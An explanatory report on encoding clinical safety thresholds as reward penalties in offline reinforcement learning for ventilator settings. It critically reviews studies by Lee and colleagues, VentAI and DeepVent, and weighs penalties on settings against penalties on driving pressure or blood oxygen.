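# Encoding clinical safety thresholds as reward penalties in reinforcement learning: avoiding harm while permitting necessary aggressive care

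## Background: how a treatment policy learns from rewards, and why high ventilator settings both help and harm

A mechanical ventilator pushes air and oxygen into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe well enough alone. Clinicians choose its settings and change them as the patient gets better or worse. For some years researchers have tried to train software to recommend those settings, often with reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a program uses numerical scores of the results to learn which choices to make. Others have applied the same approach to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where the choices are doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure.

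The designers write the score, so they can discourage treatment they consider risky by taking away points whenever the program picks a setting above a clinical threshold. But some patients need settings above that threshold.

### One patient, reviewed every four hours

A hypothetical 60-year-old woman with severe pneumonia is on a ventilator in intensive care. Every four hours, someone looks at her measurements and decides whether to change the settings.

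The *state* is what her record shows at the moment of review, such as heart rate, blood pressure, and oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood. *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, 2024) uses 15 such features plus a score for underlying risk of death. The *action* is the combination of settings for the next four hours. The paper divides three settings into bands (seven for breath size, seven for oxygen, and four for the pressure that stays in the lungs between breaths), which makes 196 possible actions. Four hours later, her new measurements form the next state, and the *reward function* turns what happened into a number.

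That number can reflect whatever the designers care about. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2023) uses a final reward of +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 if not, with smaller rewards along the way as her general condition changes. A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

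A *discount factor*, written γ, shrinks each reward in the total for every step of delay. Lee and colleagues set it at 0.99 and follow patients for up to 72 hours, or 18 steps, so a reward at the last step counts for 84 per cent of what it would have counted at the first. Kondrup and colleagues searched over several values and settled on 0.75, at which the last step counts for less than 1 per cent. Heavy discounting produces a policy that gives little weight to later outcomes, which matters for a treatment that raises oxygen now and injures the lung by tomorrow.

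The remaining concept is the *Q-value*, Q(s, a): the estimated total future reward of choosing action a in state s and acting well from then on. The standard method, Q-learning, starts from rough guesses and corrects them one recorded step at a time:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all actions a′ available in that state, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the Q-value toward its target. Suppose the current Q-value for raising the woman's oxygen is 4. Over the next four hours she earns 2 points, and the best action in her new state has a Q-value of 5. With γ at 0.99, the target is 2 + 4.95 = 6.95, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way there, from 4 to about 4.3. Now suppose the designers subtract a *penalty weight* of 3 points for each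 step at a high oxygen setting. The target falls to 3.95, and the estimate drops slightly below 4. The penalty affects the policy only by changing Q-values like this one. After many passes through data from many patients, the Q-values stop changing much, and the policy picks the action with the highest one.

### Learning from records alone

Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error, but nobody can let a program experiment on patients in intensive care. The program therefore learns *offline*, using only records of what clinicians did and what happened next. Much of the ventilator work draws on MIMIC-III, an open database of 61,532 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Offline learning has remained in use through several generations of algorithms. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) applies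 it to the care of children on a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, and restricts the policy to choices that the records support.

That restriction exists because clinicians try only a small part of what a ventilator can do, which leaves a gap in the evidence. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, divided six ventilator settings into bands and got 26,880 possible combinations, of which only 1,870 occurred in their data. The other 93 per cent have no recorded outcomes, but the algorithm may still assign them Q-values, sometimes high ones. Lee and colleagues used coarser bands and found 164 of their 196 combinations in the records. This helps, but a combination that occurs only a handful of times gives the algorithm little more to learn from than one that never occurs.

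The maximum in the formula can select an action because its value is overestimated. Suppose three patients in a state like the woman's once received enormous breaths, and all three happened to recover. The estimate for that action would be too high, so the maximum would select it, and the error would spread backwards into the Q-values of earlier states. A program that could act would try the enormous breaths, observe the poor outcomes and correct its estimate, but an offline program can't do this. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a policy might recommend excessive pressures merely because they were associated with better 90-day survival in a narrow, biased subset of the data.

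Kondrup and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a common Q-learning method on MIMIC-III. It often recommended breaths above 15 mL per kilogram of body weight, roughly double the usual size. Clinicians rarely give such breaths. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine, Hallawa and colleagues, 2021) reports counts that put them at 131 of 36,225 decisions in a test set from the same database. A more direct sign of overrating was that the estimated values for Kondrup and colleagues' policy exceeded 1, the highest possible total in the evaluation. They suggest that the inflated values caused the strange recommendations, which is plausible, though they did not prove it. The failure is not inevitable, since the simpler Q-learning system that Peine and colleagues built on the same database avoided breaths above 15 mL/kg completely.

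Records can also make a treatment look more harmful than it is. Clinicians give the most oxygen to the sickest patients, who also die most often, so a careless analysis could attribute deaths from the disease to the oxygen. Statisticians call this confounding, and more data of the same kind will not remove it.

The usual remedy for overestimated actions is *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which adds two terms to the training objective. One lowers Q-values across all actions, and the other raises them for the actions clinicians took, so a rarely seen action gets a low estimate unless the data strongly support it. When Kondrup and colleagues added these terms to their method, most of the breaths it recommended were between 5 and 7.5 mL/kg.

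Clinical penalties are still needed with CQL because a penalty tied to a clinical threshold adds information about harm, while CQL lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data, whether or not they are harmful. The percentages in Peine and colleagues imply that clinicians in MIMIC-III chose tidal volumes above 10 mL/kg in nearly a fifth of decisions, so CQL would do little to discourage them. CQL also marks down settings that clinicians reserve for a few desperate cases, even when those settings are right. Yu and colleagues criticize the standard version for often producing overly cautious policies for this reason.

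Researchers also can't try the finished policy on patients, so they estimate from past records how it would have performed. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), a common but imperfect method, learns the new policy's Q-values from the recorded steps and averages them over patients' starting states.

### What the settings do to the lung

Four quantities recur throughout the ventilator work.

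*Tidal volume* is the amount of air in each breath, given in mL per kilogram of ideal (or predicted) body weight, which clinicians calculate from height and sex because lung size depends on height rather than body fat. For a woman with a predicted weight of 60 kg, 6 mL/kg is a breath of 360 mL and 10 mL/kg is 600 mL. *FiO2* is the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled gas, from 0.21 (room air) to 1.0 (pure oxygen). *PEEP*, positive end-expiratory pressure, is the pressure the ventilator maintains between breaths to keep the lungs from collapsing. Clinicians set these three values, whereas *SpO2* is a result: the oxygen saturation of the blood, in per cent, measured by a sensor on the skin. In the MIMIC-III patients of Peine and colleagues, the average settings were a tidal volume of 8.3 mL/kg, an FiO2 of 0.46 and a PEEP of 6 cmH2O.

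The ventilator can itself damage the lung. *Physiology-guided personalized mechanical ventilation to prevent ventilator-induced lung injury* (Merola, Battaglini and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to animal experiments. Very high airway pressures severely injured rats' lungs, but adding PEEP prevented swelling even at the same peak pressure, so peak pressure could not fully explain the injury. Later experiments pointed to overstretching from excessive tidal volume.

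How much a breath stretches the lung depends on how much of the lung is open. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation that pneumonia can cause, parts of the lung fill with fluid or collapse. The same breath then goes into a smaller space, which physicians call the "baby lung". *Driving pressure*, the pressure that inflates the lung with each breath, is a rough measure of the strain. It equals the tidal volume divided by the compliance, which is the volume that the lungs and chest accept per unit of pressure. If the woman's compliance were 50 mL per cmH2O, a 600 mL breath would need a driving pressure of 12 cmH2O. At half that compliance, the same breath would need 24 cmH2O, and a 360 mL breath would need about 14. Observational studies that Merola and colleagues review link driving pressures below 15 cmH2O with better survival. A breath of 10 mL/kg can therefore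 do more harm in one patient than in another.

Besides overstretching the lung, ventilation can injure it when unstable regions collapse and reopen with every breath, because the shearing damages their lining. PEEP can prevent this by holding those regions open, but too much PEEP overstretches the regions that were already open and hinders the return of blood to the heart. Injured lung tissue also releases inflammatory substances into the blood, which can harm the kidneys, liver and brain.

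High concentrations of oxygen damage the lungs both chemically and mechanically. According to *Advances in research on hyperoxia-induced acute lung injury*, long exposure causes oxidative stress and inflammation that kill cells lining the air sacs, and the lung's small blood vessels may begin to leak after as little as 14 hours. *Impact of Supplemental Oxygen on Cardiovascular Physiology* describes the mechanical effect. Nitrogen, which makes up most of ordinary air, helps hold the air sacs open. High oxygen washes it out, some of the sacs collapse, and the patient may then need still more oxygen or more pressure.

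It is less clear whether this increases deaths at the doses most patients receive. Martin, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients*, cut oxygen exposure by 29 per cent in half of 16,500 patients and found no fall in deaths at 90 days (35.4 per cent, against 34.9 per cent under usual care). But typical FiO2 in the two groups was only 0.31 and 0.35, so the trial provides little evidence about settings of 0.6 and above. Signs of harm were stronger in a trial, described in *Heterogeneity of treatment effect*, that gave patients with septic shock pure oxygen for 24 hours. The investigators stopped it early on safety grounds. The pure-oxygen group had more serious adverse events and more deaths, though the difference in deaths was not statistically significant.

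### Why some patients need them anyway

In this report, an *aggressive setting* is one at or above the threshold the designers chose. Lee and colleagues set the thresholds at a tidal volume of 10 mL/kg and an FiO2 of 0.6. They say that a policy that never crosses these thresholds "is not feasible" because it would fail patients in critical condition.

The case is strong for oxygen. If the woman with pneumonia has an SpO2 of 84 per cent at an FiO2 of 0.6, clinicians following the standard ARDS tables, reproduced in *Setting the optimal positive end-expiratory pressure*, would step PEEP and FiO2 up together until SpO2 reached 88 to 95 per cent. The more widely known table ends at pure oxygen with a PEEP of 18 to 24. Routine care of a severe case therefore goes well past an FiO2 of 0.6 and may stay there. *Managing Persistent Hypoxemia* notes that oxygenation improves in most ARDS patients after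 24 hours of routine care, but it also describes a persistent form in which blood oxygen remains low on an FiO2 of 0.8 to 1.0 for more than 12 to 24 hours. With one review every four hours, a policy that kept a patient at that level for a day would be penalised six times for exceeding the threshold.

The case for large breaths is weaker. A larger tidal volume clears more carbon dioxide and can temporarily raise SpO2, which is why Lee and colleagues want to keep it available. But the patients with the worst lungs often have the least open lung to stretch, so the need for large breaths and the danger from them increase together. A well-designed reward would presumably treat the two settings differently, or at least its designers would have a reason for treating them alike.

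Clinicians do not strike this balance well enough for a program simply to copy them. *Hyperoxemia and excess oxygen use in early acute respiratory distress syndrome* reports on 459 patients who received an FiO2 above 0.9 on their first day with ARDS. Of these, 11 per cent had too little oxygen in the blood and 38 per cent had too much. About two in five of all the study's patients with too little oxygen in the blood were on an FiO2 of 0.5 or less. A penalty should discourage a high FiO2 in patients with too much oxygen in the blood, without discouraging a high or increased FiO2 in patients with too little. A penalty based only on FiO2 cannot do this, because it does not distinguish between these patients.

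Kondrup and colleagues faced a small version of this problem. They based their step-by-step reward on APACHE II, a standard score of how ill a patient is, but removed FiO2 from it. Including FiO2 might have rewarded the policy for keeping it in the normal range, although a patient short of oxygen can benefit greatly from a brief increase. Removing it avoids punishing necessary oxygen, but the reward then does not directly discourage unnecessary oxygen. A penalty has to discourage unnecessary oxygen while staying small enough that, for a patient like the woman with pneumonia, the high setting still has the best Q-value for as long as she needs it.

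## A ventilator study that penalised high tidal volume and high oxygen

Lee and colleagues tried about the simplest penalty possible, a fixed amount for every four-hour step at or above a threshold, the same for every patient. Lee and Aswani are engineers at Berkeley, and Mahendra works in paediatric intensive care at the University of California, San Francisco. They posted a first version as *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation* (Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, 2024), then changed the reward and the simulator before publishing the study in 2025. The two versions disagree in places.

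### The reward

In the published version, the reward for one step is:

r = ΔSpO2 · I(both readings < 95) − α · I(tidal volume ≥ 10 mL/kg) − β · I(FiO2 ≥ 0.6)

ΔSpO2 is the change in blood oxygen saturation over the four hours. Each I(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The penalty weights are α = 0.375 and β = 0.75, in percentage points of SpO2 like the first term. A step at high oxygen therefore lowers the reward as much as a 0.75-point drop in saturation.

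The condition on the first term is new in the published version. The first version counted every rise, so taking a patient from 96 to 99 earned as much as taking one from 86 to 89. Ignoring changes above 95 removes that incentive to give oxygen to patients who already have plenty. But a rise from 93 to 96 now earns nothing, because the second reading is not below 95. A fall from 97 to 90 is not penalised, and a recovery from 90 to 94 then earns 4 points, so in principle a policy could gain reward by letting a patient's reading fall and then raising it most of the way back.

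The penalties start a little below the stated thresholds. The policy chooses bands rather than exact values, and Lee and colleagues penalise any band that contains a threshold. The band containing 10 mL/kg begins at 9.12, and the one containing an FiO2 of 0.6 begins at 0.55. That leaves five of the seven tidal volume bands and three of the seven oxygen bands free of charge, or 60 of the 196 combinations. Within the penalised bands the charge is flat: an FiO2 of 0.55 costs the same as pure oxygen. (Other designers make the charge grow with the excess.)

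The formula also scores short and long needs for high oxygen very differently, because it rewards a rise in saturation once but applies the penalty at every step. Suppose the woman with pneumonia needs an FiO2 of 0.7 to raise her SpO2 from 84 to 90 and keep it there. Her first step scores 6 − 0.75 = 5.25, and every later step at 90 scores −0.75. After eight steps, or 32 hours, the penalties have cancelled the gain. Over the full 72 hours she would total −7.5, ignoring the small discount, while leaving her at 84 would total zero if nothing else changed. These totals are calculated from the formula, not reported in the study, and a real patient left at 84 might well get worse and lose points that way. Still, a weight that looks small beside a single rise in saturation can outweigh that rise in a patient who stays sick for two days.

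### Why they did not forbid the settings

Lee and colleagues keep high settings among the policy's choices, even though they can be dangerous, because patients in critical condition may need them.

This is hard to dispute for oxygen. ARDSnet's *Mechanical Ventilation Protocol Summary* (2008), a one-page card from the US research network on ARDS, gives the standard tables of oxygen and PEEP. In one table, nine of the 14 steps use an FiO2 of 0.6 or more. A policy that had to stay below 0.6 could not go past the step with an FiO2 of 0.5 and a PEEP of 10.

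A ban would also affect many patients. In *Hyperoxemia and excess oxygen use in early acute respiratory distress syndrome*, 53 per cent of patients with normal blood oxygen and 69 per cent of those with low blood oxygen were on an FiO2 of 0.6 or more on their first day with ARDS, a total of 760 people. Some of them could probably have managed on less, but many could not. The problem the ban is meant to solve is real, since 400 patients with too much oxygen in their blood were also at or above this threshold. But the ban would take the setting away from nearly two patients with normal or low blood oxygen for every one with an excess.

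The ARDSnet card does not similarly support large breaths. It tells clinicians to start patients at 8 mL/kg and reduce this to 6, in steps of 1 mL/kg at intervals of no more than two hours, so a clinician following it would never reach 10 mL/kg. Yet Lee and colleagues gave tidal volume a smaller weight than oxygen, although clinical need would suggest the opposite. They found their weights by numerical search, so the difference may not reflect a clinical judgement.

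### The patients, the policies and the simulator

Lee and colleagues used 10,739 ventilation events from MIMIC-III, 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. The patients were adults who spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator in a mode where clinicians set the size of each breath.

They compared a neural network that imitates the clinicians, which stands in for current practice, with a neural network trained by conservative Q-learning and with decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients by a short series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether SpO2 is below 97.6, and gives the same combination of settings to every patient in the same final group. Doctors can read and check a small tree, which they can't do with a neural network, and much of the study examines what is lost in exchange for that readability. They trained one tree with up to three levels of tests and another with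 up to five. They trained the conservative network and both trees once with the penalties and once with α and β set to zero.

The researchers chose the weights by trying a grid of values and looking for the best trade-off between rising saturation and time at aggressive settings. In the first version, they ran this search with the neural network and used the same weights for the trees. The published version also uses a single pair of weights for every penalised policy.

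For off-policy evaluation, Lee and colleagues built a simulator. Given a patient's state and the chosen settings, it finds recorded patients with a similar state, settings and underlying risk of death, and averages what happened to them over the next four hours. It gives closer matches more weight and ignores any beyond a set distance. The average becomes the patient's new state, the policy chooses settings again, and the process repeats for as long as the real patient's recorded episode lasted.

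The table gives the results Lee and colleagues report for the test patients. The fourth column is a calculation that assumes 2,148 test patients (20 per cent of 10,739) and one simulated episode for each.

| Policy | Penalties | Episodes ending at SpO2 of 95 or above (%) | Episodes ending below 95 (calculated) | Average SpO2 change in episodes ending below 95 | Steps at high tidal volume (%) | Steps at high FiO2 (%) |
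|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of clinicians | – | 98.10 | 41 | −0.47 | 24.19 | 25.57 |
| Neural network | No | 98.99 | 22 | 0.04 | 15.63 | 37.68 |
| Neural network | Yes | 99.87 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 11.75 |
| Tree, 3 levels | No | 99.75 | 5 | −0.32 | 1.22 | 60.86 |
| Tree, 3 levels | Yes | 99.03 | 21 | −1.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tree, 5 levels | No | 100 | 0 | – | 0.86 | 99.25 |
| Tree, 5 levels | Yes | 99.70 | 6 | −1.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

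### Almost everyone on high oxygen, or no one

The five-level tree gave high oxygen in 99.25 per cent of steps when the reward included no penalties, and in none when it included them. Both results make sense given what the tree was maximising.

Without penalties, nothing in the reward favoured less oxygen. Raising FiO2 tends to raise SpO2 within the four hours that the reward measures, while any lung damage counts only if it lowers saturation later. For a patient whose SpO2 is already above 95%, high and low oxygen both score zero. So a tree that gives everybody high oxygen gains a little from the patients who need it and loses nothing on the rest. The unpenalised neural network used high oxygen less often than the tree, but still more often than the imitated clinicians did.

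The table's usual measure of success, an episode ending with an SpO2 of 95 or above, can't show whether a policy overuses oxygen. The ARDSnet target is 88 to 95, and much of what would be too much oxygen under the ARDSnet card counts as a success here. The tree that put nearly everyone on high oxygen therefore scores best of the seven policies, with every episode ending at 95 or above.

With penalties, the same inflexibility had the opposite effect. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the algorithm that builds the trees and tested it on a simulated robot steering around obstacles. The algorithm is called conservative because it limits the tree's growth, and it is not a form of conservative Q-learning. It starts by putting every state in one group and assigning them all the same action. It then considers tests that would divide a group in two, estimates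 how much the total reward would rise if each half had its own best action, and weights that gain by how often the states in each half occur. It splits the group only if the weighted gain exceeds a threshold, which slowly falls until a split qualifies and then resets.

A made-up group of 100 patients shows how this affects a penalty. High oxygen would raise SpO2 by 4 points in five of them and do nothing for the other 95. Giving it to everyone gains 20 points of saturation but incurs 75 in penalties, so the whole group gets low oxygen, including the five who needed more. Without the penalty, the whole group would get high oxygen, because the total gain is positive. At these weights, high oxygen becomes the group's best action only when at least 19 of the 100 need it.

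Splitting the five patients into their own group would solve this, gaining 4 − 0.75 = 3.25 points for each, or about 16 in total. But a different split that gained half a point for each of 50 patients would gain 25, so the tree would make that one first. A tree with three levels can have at most eight final groups, and one with five levels at most 32, so there may be no group left for the rare patients. If they never get their own, the 0.75-point penalty has the same effect as a ban, although the designers never wrote one.

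Lee and colleagues likewise blame the combination of penalties and few final groups, but rarity is probably not the only cause. They describe half of a four-level tree trained with the penalties, the half for patients with an SpO2 below 97.6. It has a branch for people with carbon dioxide levels of 92.1 mmHg or more, over twice the normal level. The algorithm can therefore separate out unusual patients, but it did not give them more oxygen. Every group in that half of the tree gets an FiO2 of 0.4 to 0.5, so the woman with pneumonia, who has an SpO2 of 84 on an FiO2 of 0.6, would have her oxygen turned down.

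The reward may explain some of this. Only 13 per cent of patients began with an SpO2 of 95 or less, so for most patients, at least at the start, high oxygen could bring no reward and would incur a penalty of 0.75. The weights may matter too. If they were tuned on the neural network in the published version, as they were in the first, nobody checked whether the trees would still have made some use of high oxygen with a smaller β.

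A neural network does not have to put patients in a few groups, so it can assign high oxygen a good Q-value in one state and a bad one in a fairly similar state. Adding the penalties cut the network's use of high oxygen from 37.68 to 11.75 per cent of steps and nearly eliminated large breaths, as the designers wanted. The table doesn't show whether the right patients got high oxygen, because a policy that gave it at random in 11.75 per cent of steps would produce the same figure.

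### How much weight the numbers can bear

Lee and colleagues take the falls in saturation under the penalised trees (−1.19 and −1.87) as a sign that these policies are less effective for patients who require aggressive treatment, and contrast them with the gain of 0.63 under the penalised neural network. By the calculation in the table, the 0.63 is an average over about three episodes and the −1.87 over about six. The simulator's SpO2 predictions were off by an average of 1.56 points at each four-hour step, so it could easily produce an average gain of 0.63 over three episodes by chance.

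The average also has a problem that more patients would not fix. It covers only the episodes that ended below 95, and these are different patients under each policy. If a policy brings the easier cases up to 95, they drop out of its average and only the harder ones remain. The five-level penalised tree has the worst average in the table, but it left only about six patients below 95, compared with about 41 for the imitation of the clinicians. By that count, the tree did better than current practice. Comparing the change in saturation for one fixed group, such as the 13 per cent who started at 95 or below, would have been more informative.

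So the case against the penalised trees depends on the settings they recommend rather than on the −1.87. A policy that never goes above an FiO2 of 0.55 cannot give a severely ill patient the oxygen that the standard tables call for, however it performs in a simulator.

The neural network's rate of high oxygen was also unstable. On the validation data that Lee and colleagues used to choose the weights, the penalised network used large breaths in 1.13 per cent of steps and high oxygen in 3.46 per cent. On the test patients, large breaths fell to 0.76 per cent, but high oxygen more than tripled to 11.75 per cent. The test patients may have been sicker, or the chosen weights may have looked best on the validation data by chance. Either way, a designer who picked β to keep high oxygen at around 3 per cent would have missed that target on the test patients.

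The first version of the study gives more reason for doubt. Its selected weights were larger, 0.75 for tidal volume and 3 for oxygen, yet the penalised network used high oxygen in 17.19 per cent of steps, against 6.62 per cent for the unpenalised one. It also used large breaths more often (7.12 per cent against 2.22). Penalties should have the opposite effect, and the training, the simulator or that version's reward could explain the result. In the published version, the effect is in the expected direction. Penalties may plausibly make a neural network use high oxygen less often, but this study alone is weak evidence that they do.

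The result for the trees was much more consistent between versions. In both, penalised trees with three and five levels chose aggressive settings in 0 per cent of steps, despite the different rewards and weights. This looked less harmful in the first version, which reported the average rise in SpO2 over all patients. On that measure, the five-level penalised tree gained 0.55 points, the same as the penalised network. Most patients on a ventilator do not need high oxygen at any given moment, so a policy that withholds it from everyone can still have a good average. The problem became visible only when Lee and colleagues looked separately at patients whose SpO2 ended below 95 per cent, although that analysis was imperfect.

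### What the simulator may hide

The simulator averages the outcomes of similar recorded patients, so it produces few emergencies. Suppose that ten recorded patients resembled the woman with pneumonia and received the same settings. Four hours later, nine had an SpO2 of 93 and the tenth had crashed to 70. The simulator would put her at 90.7 and continue from there. No simulated patient would have the crash, so no policy would be tested on treating it or penalised for causing it. This might be one reason why at least 98 per cent of episodes ended at an SpO2 of 95 or above under every policy in the table, including one that gave high oxygen to nearly everyone and one that gave it to no one.

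Work on sepsis shows that averaging can make bad policies look good. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) examined a public simulator built from MIMIC-III. Where clinicians had rarely tried a treatment, the simulator assumes that it works as well as the average of the common ones. On this assumption, a policy that picks treatments at random has an expected survival of 0.780, almost the same as the clinicians' 0.782. When Alif and colleagues assumed instead that every rarely tried treatment kills the patient, expected survival fell to 0.008 for the random policy and 0.416 for the clinicians. The true values lie somewhere in between, but we can't determine them from the records. The comparison with the ventilator simulator is not exact, because that simulator averages over similar patients rather than over other treatments. But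 it also depends on matches in the records, and these are scarcest for unusual settings in very sick patients, where a penalty on aggressive treatment matters most.

The four-hour steps smooth the data further. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) found that averaging blood sugar over such intervals often hid dangerous highs and lows in intensive care patients on insulin. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell within the same interval, the processed data could also make the change appear to come first, and this happened to more than 70 per cent of such pairs. In simulated diabetic patients, policies trained on four-hour data did worse than the treatment they had learned from, yet fitted Q-evaluation on the processed data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies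 achieved.

Nobody has shown that the same happens with ventilators, and the details of the data processing differ, but it plausibly could. If a patient's saturation drops at 1:00 and a nurse raises the oxygen at 1:30, a four-hour record might show only high oxygen followed by a poor reading. A policy trained on enough such records would learn that oxygen does not help much, and a penalty on high oxygen would make it even less likely to recommend oxygen when a patient needs it.

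Lee and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They warn that biased data and limited exploration can affect both training and evaluation, and they ask for tests on other databases before any clinical use. They add that the records do not contain the clinicians' goals, so a doctor who accepted a low saturation on purpose looks the same as one who failed to raise it. Their other checks did not resolve the matter. Fitted Q-evaluation rated the neural networks above the trees, while their own simulator favoured the penalised policies over the unpenalised ones. They suggest that the simulator result may come from the penalties in the score itself, in which case we can learn little about the patients from it. Yu and colleagues have since tested ventilator policies differently, on 98 "digital twins", in which equations for the lungs and circulation determine how each simulated patient responds.

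## Choosing what to penalise and where to draw the line

Lee and colleagues searched for their penalty weights numerically but fixed the thresholds of 10 mL/kg and 0.6 beforehand. They penalised the settings themselves. A designer could instead penalise a measured effect of the settings, such as driving pressure or blood oxygen level, or drop penalties and score only whether the patient survives.

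### Scoring only survival

Survival is the outcome that matters most, and a reward based on it needs no threshold that might be wrong. If high oxygen kills people, patients who received it will have died more often, and the Q-value of giving it should fall without an added penalty.

Peine and colleagues tried this in 2021 with a system called VentAI. The reward was +100 if a patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. The table compares VentAI's choices with the clinicians' over 36,225 decisions. The shares are calculated from the changes the paper reports.

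| Setting | Clinicians (% of decisions) | VentAI (% of decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume 2.5–5 mL/kg | 0.1 | 6.8 |
| Tidal volume 5–7.5 mL/kg | 17.0 | 51.5 |
| Tidal volume 7.5–10 mL/kg | 62.0 | 30.5 |
| Tidal volume above 10 mL/kg | 19.0 | 8.8 |
| FiO2 0.50–0.55 | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| FiO2 above 0.55 | 6.2 | 2.5 |

VentAI cut the use of FiO2 above 0.55 by 59.8 per cent, although its reward had no term for oxygen. This reduction does not show that penalties are unnecessary, because VentAI also chose an FiO2 of 0.50 to 0.55 far more often (up 140.3 per cent), so the share of decisions above 0.50 rose from about 11 to 15 per cent. It also still gave breaths above 10 mL/kg in nearly one decision in eleven.

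The oddest change is that VentAI chose very small breaths, of 2.5 to 5 mL/kg, about 2,450 times in the test set, while clinicians chose them about 47 times. For the 60 kg woman with pneumonia, that is a breath of 150 to 300 mL, which might not clear enough carbon dioxide. Some patients may do well on such breaths, but the records contain too few examples to show which ones. A penalty on large breaths would not have prevented this shift and might have made it worse.

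VentAI's average return was 83.3 by the paper's off-policy estimate, against 51.1 for the clinicians. This difference is hard to interpret. Two patients whom Peine and colleagues use as illustrations died under their doctors' care, and VentAI was assigned returns of +96 and +98 for them, but nobody can know whether they would have lived under VentAI. Peine and colleagues also expect a smaller advantage on newer data, because many doctors have since adopted gentler ventilation.

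A survival reward also gives the agent little information about which ventilator settings caused harm. The agent receives one number after as many as 18 decisions, and a death may have had nothing to do with the ventilator. If the ventilator injures a patient's lungs and she needs three more weeks in intensive care, the agent still receives +100 as long as she lives. Peine and colleagues suggested that a reward tied to the risk of lung injury might connect the settings more directly to their consequences, which supports using something like a penalty.

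In 2022, Kondrup and colleagues took a step in that direction with DeepVent, the conservative Q-learning system described earlier. They kept a final reward for survival and added a small reward at each step:

r = (A′ − A) / (A_max − A_min)

A is the patient's score on a modified APACHE II scale, A′ is the score four hours later, and the denominator is the scale's full range. (As printed, the formula rewards a rising score, though a higher score means a sicker patient. This is presumably a misprint, since the paper describes a reward for improvement.)

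Kondrup and colleagues removed respiratory rate from the scale for the same reason as FiO2: the reward might otherwise have favoured a normal value in patients who needed an abnormal one. Nine measures remained, including blood pressure, heart rate, kidney function, blood acidity and level of consciousness. Blood oxygen is not among them, so the step reward doesn't directly encourage correcting a dangerously low level, and an SpO2 of 84% is not penalised until it affects one of the nine measures.

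The step reward made little difference to DeepVent's estimated value. Fitted Q-evaluation gave 0.743 with the reward and 0.729 without it, compared with 0.502 for the clinicians, out of a maximum of 1.

VentAI and DeepVent both learned from MIMIC-III with rewards built around 90-day survival, yet they recommend different ventilator settings. VentAI chose a PEEP below 5 cmH2O 27 per cent less often than the clinicians did, and chose 5 to 9 more often. DeepVent put most of its recommendations between 0 and 5. VentAI mostly avoided an FiO2 above 0.55, while DeepVent recommended it often, as the clinicians did. Each paper presents its own PEEP settings as consistent with clinical evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems used different algorithms and patient features. But if survival records clearly showed which settings do harm, the two policies should have been more similar.

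### Penalising the setting or its effect

Penalising a setting is appealing because the policy controls it completely. The record nearly always contains it, a doctor can check it at a glance, and the penalty falls on the choice itself rather than on a later event. The drawback is that the same breath strains a stiff lung much more than a healthy one.

Driving pressure accounts for that difference. Amato and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Driving pressure and survival in the acute respiratory distress syndrome* because it scales the breath to the part of the lung that still works, whereas mL/kg scales it to the healthy lung a person of that height would have. They analysed 3,562 ARDS patients from nine randomised trials. According to *Management of severe acute respiratory distress syndrome*, a guide for clinicians, driving pressure separated high-risk from low-risk patients better than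 the other ventilator variables, and reductions in it were associated with better survival. The guide suggests that the best target may be below 15 cmH2O.

A breath can incur a penalty on tidal volume but not on driving pressure, or the reverse. If the woman's compliance fell to 20 mL per cmH2O, a standard breath of 6 mL/kg would need a driving pressure of 18 cmH2O. A pressure penalty starting at 15 cmH2O would apply to that breath, but a volume penalty starting at 10 mL/kg would not. With a compliance of 60, a 10 mL/kg breath would need a driving pressure of only 10, so only the volume penalty would apply. A pressure penalty also lets the policy comply by finding a PEEP that opens more of the lung, as well as by shrinking the breath.

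But driving pressure is difficult to use. Amato and colleagues limited their hypothesis to patients who are not actively breathing, because the ventilator's pressure readings don't fully capture how much a patient's own effort stretches the lung. Many records also lack the measurement. Peine and colleagues left lung pressures out of VentAI because they wanted features that most hospitals could supply. And the nine trials assigned patients to ventilation strategies, not to driving pressures, so some of the association may exist because sicker lungs tend to be stiffer.

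The association may not extend beyond ARDS either. *Driving pressure is not associated with mortality in mechanically ventilated patients* covers 2,641 patients in 12 hospitals, about half of them without ARDS. Among the patients without ARDS, driving pressure was not associated with death, but each extra mL/kg of tidal volume, the cruder measure, was associated with 18 per cent higher odds of dying.

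Blood oxygen is a different kind of effect because both too little and too much are dangerous. A penalty on high SpO2, meant to discourage wasted oxygen, can penalise the policy for readings it can't change. In the British trial by Martin and colleagues, clinicians gave half the patients as little oxygen as would keep SpO2 near 90%. These patients still spent an average of about 40 hours above the target range while on room air, when the ventilator was adding no oxygen that could be reduced. A penalty on SpO2 above 92% would have applied at about ten of these four-hour steps per patient.

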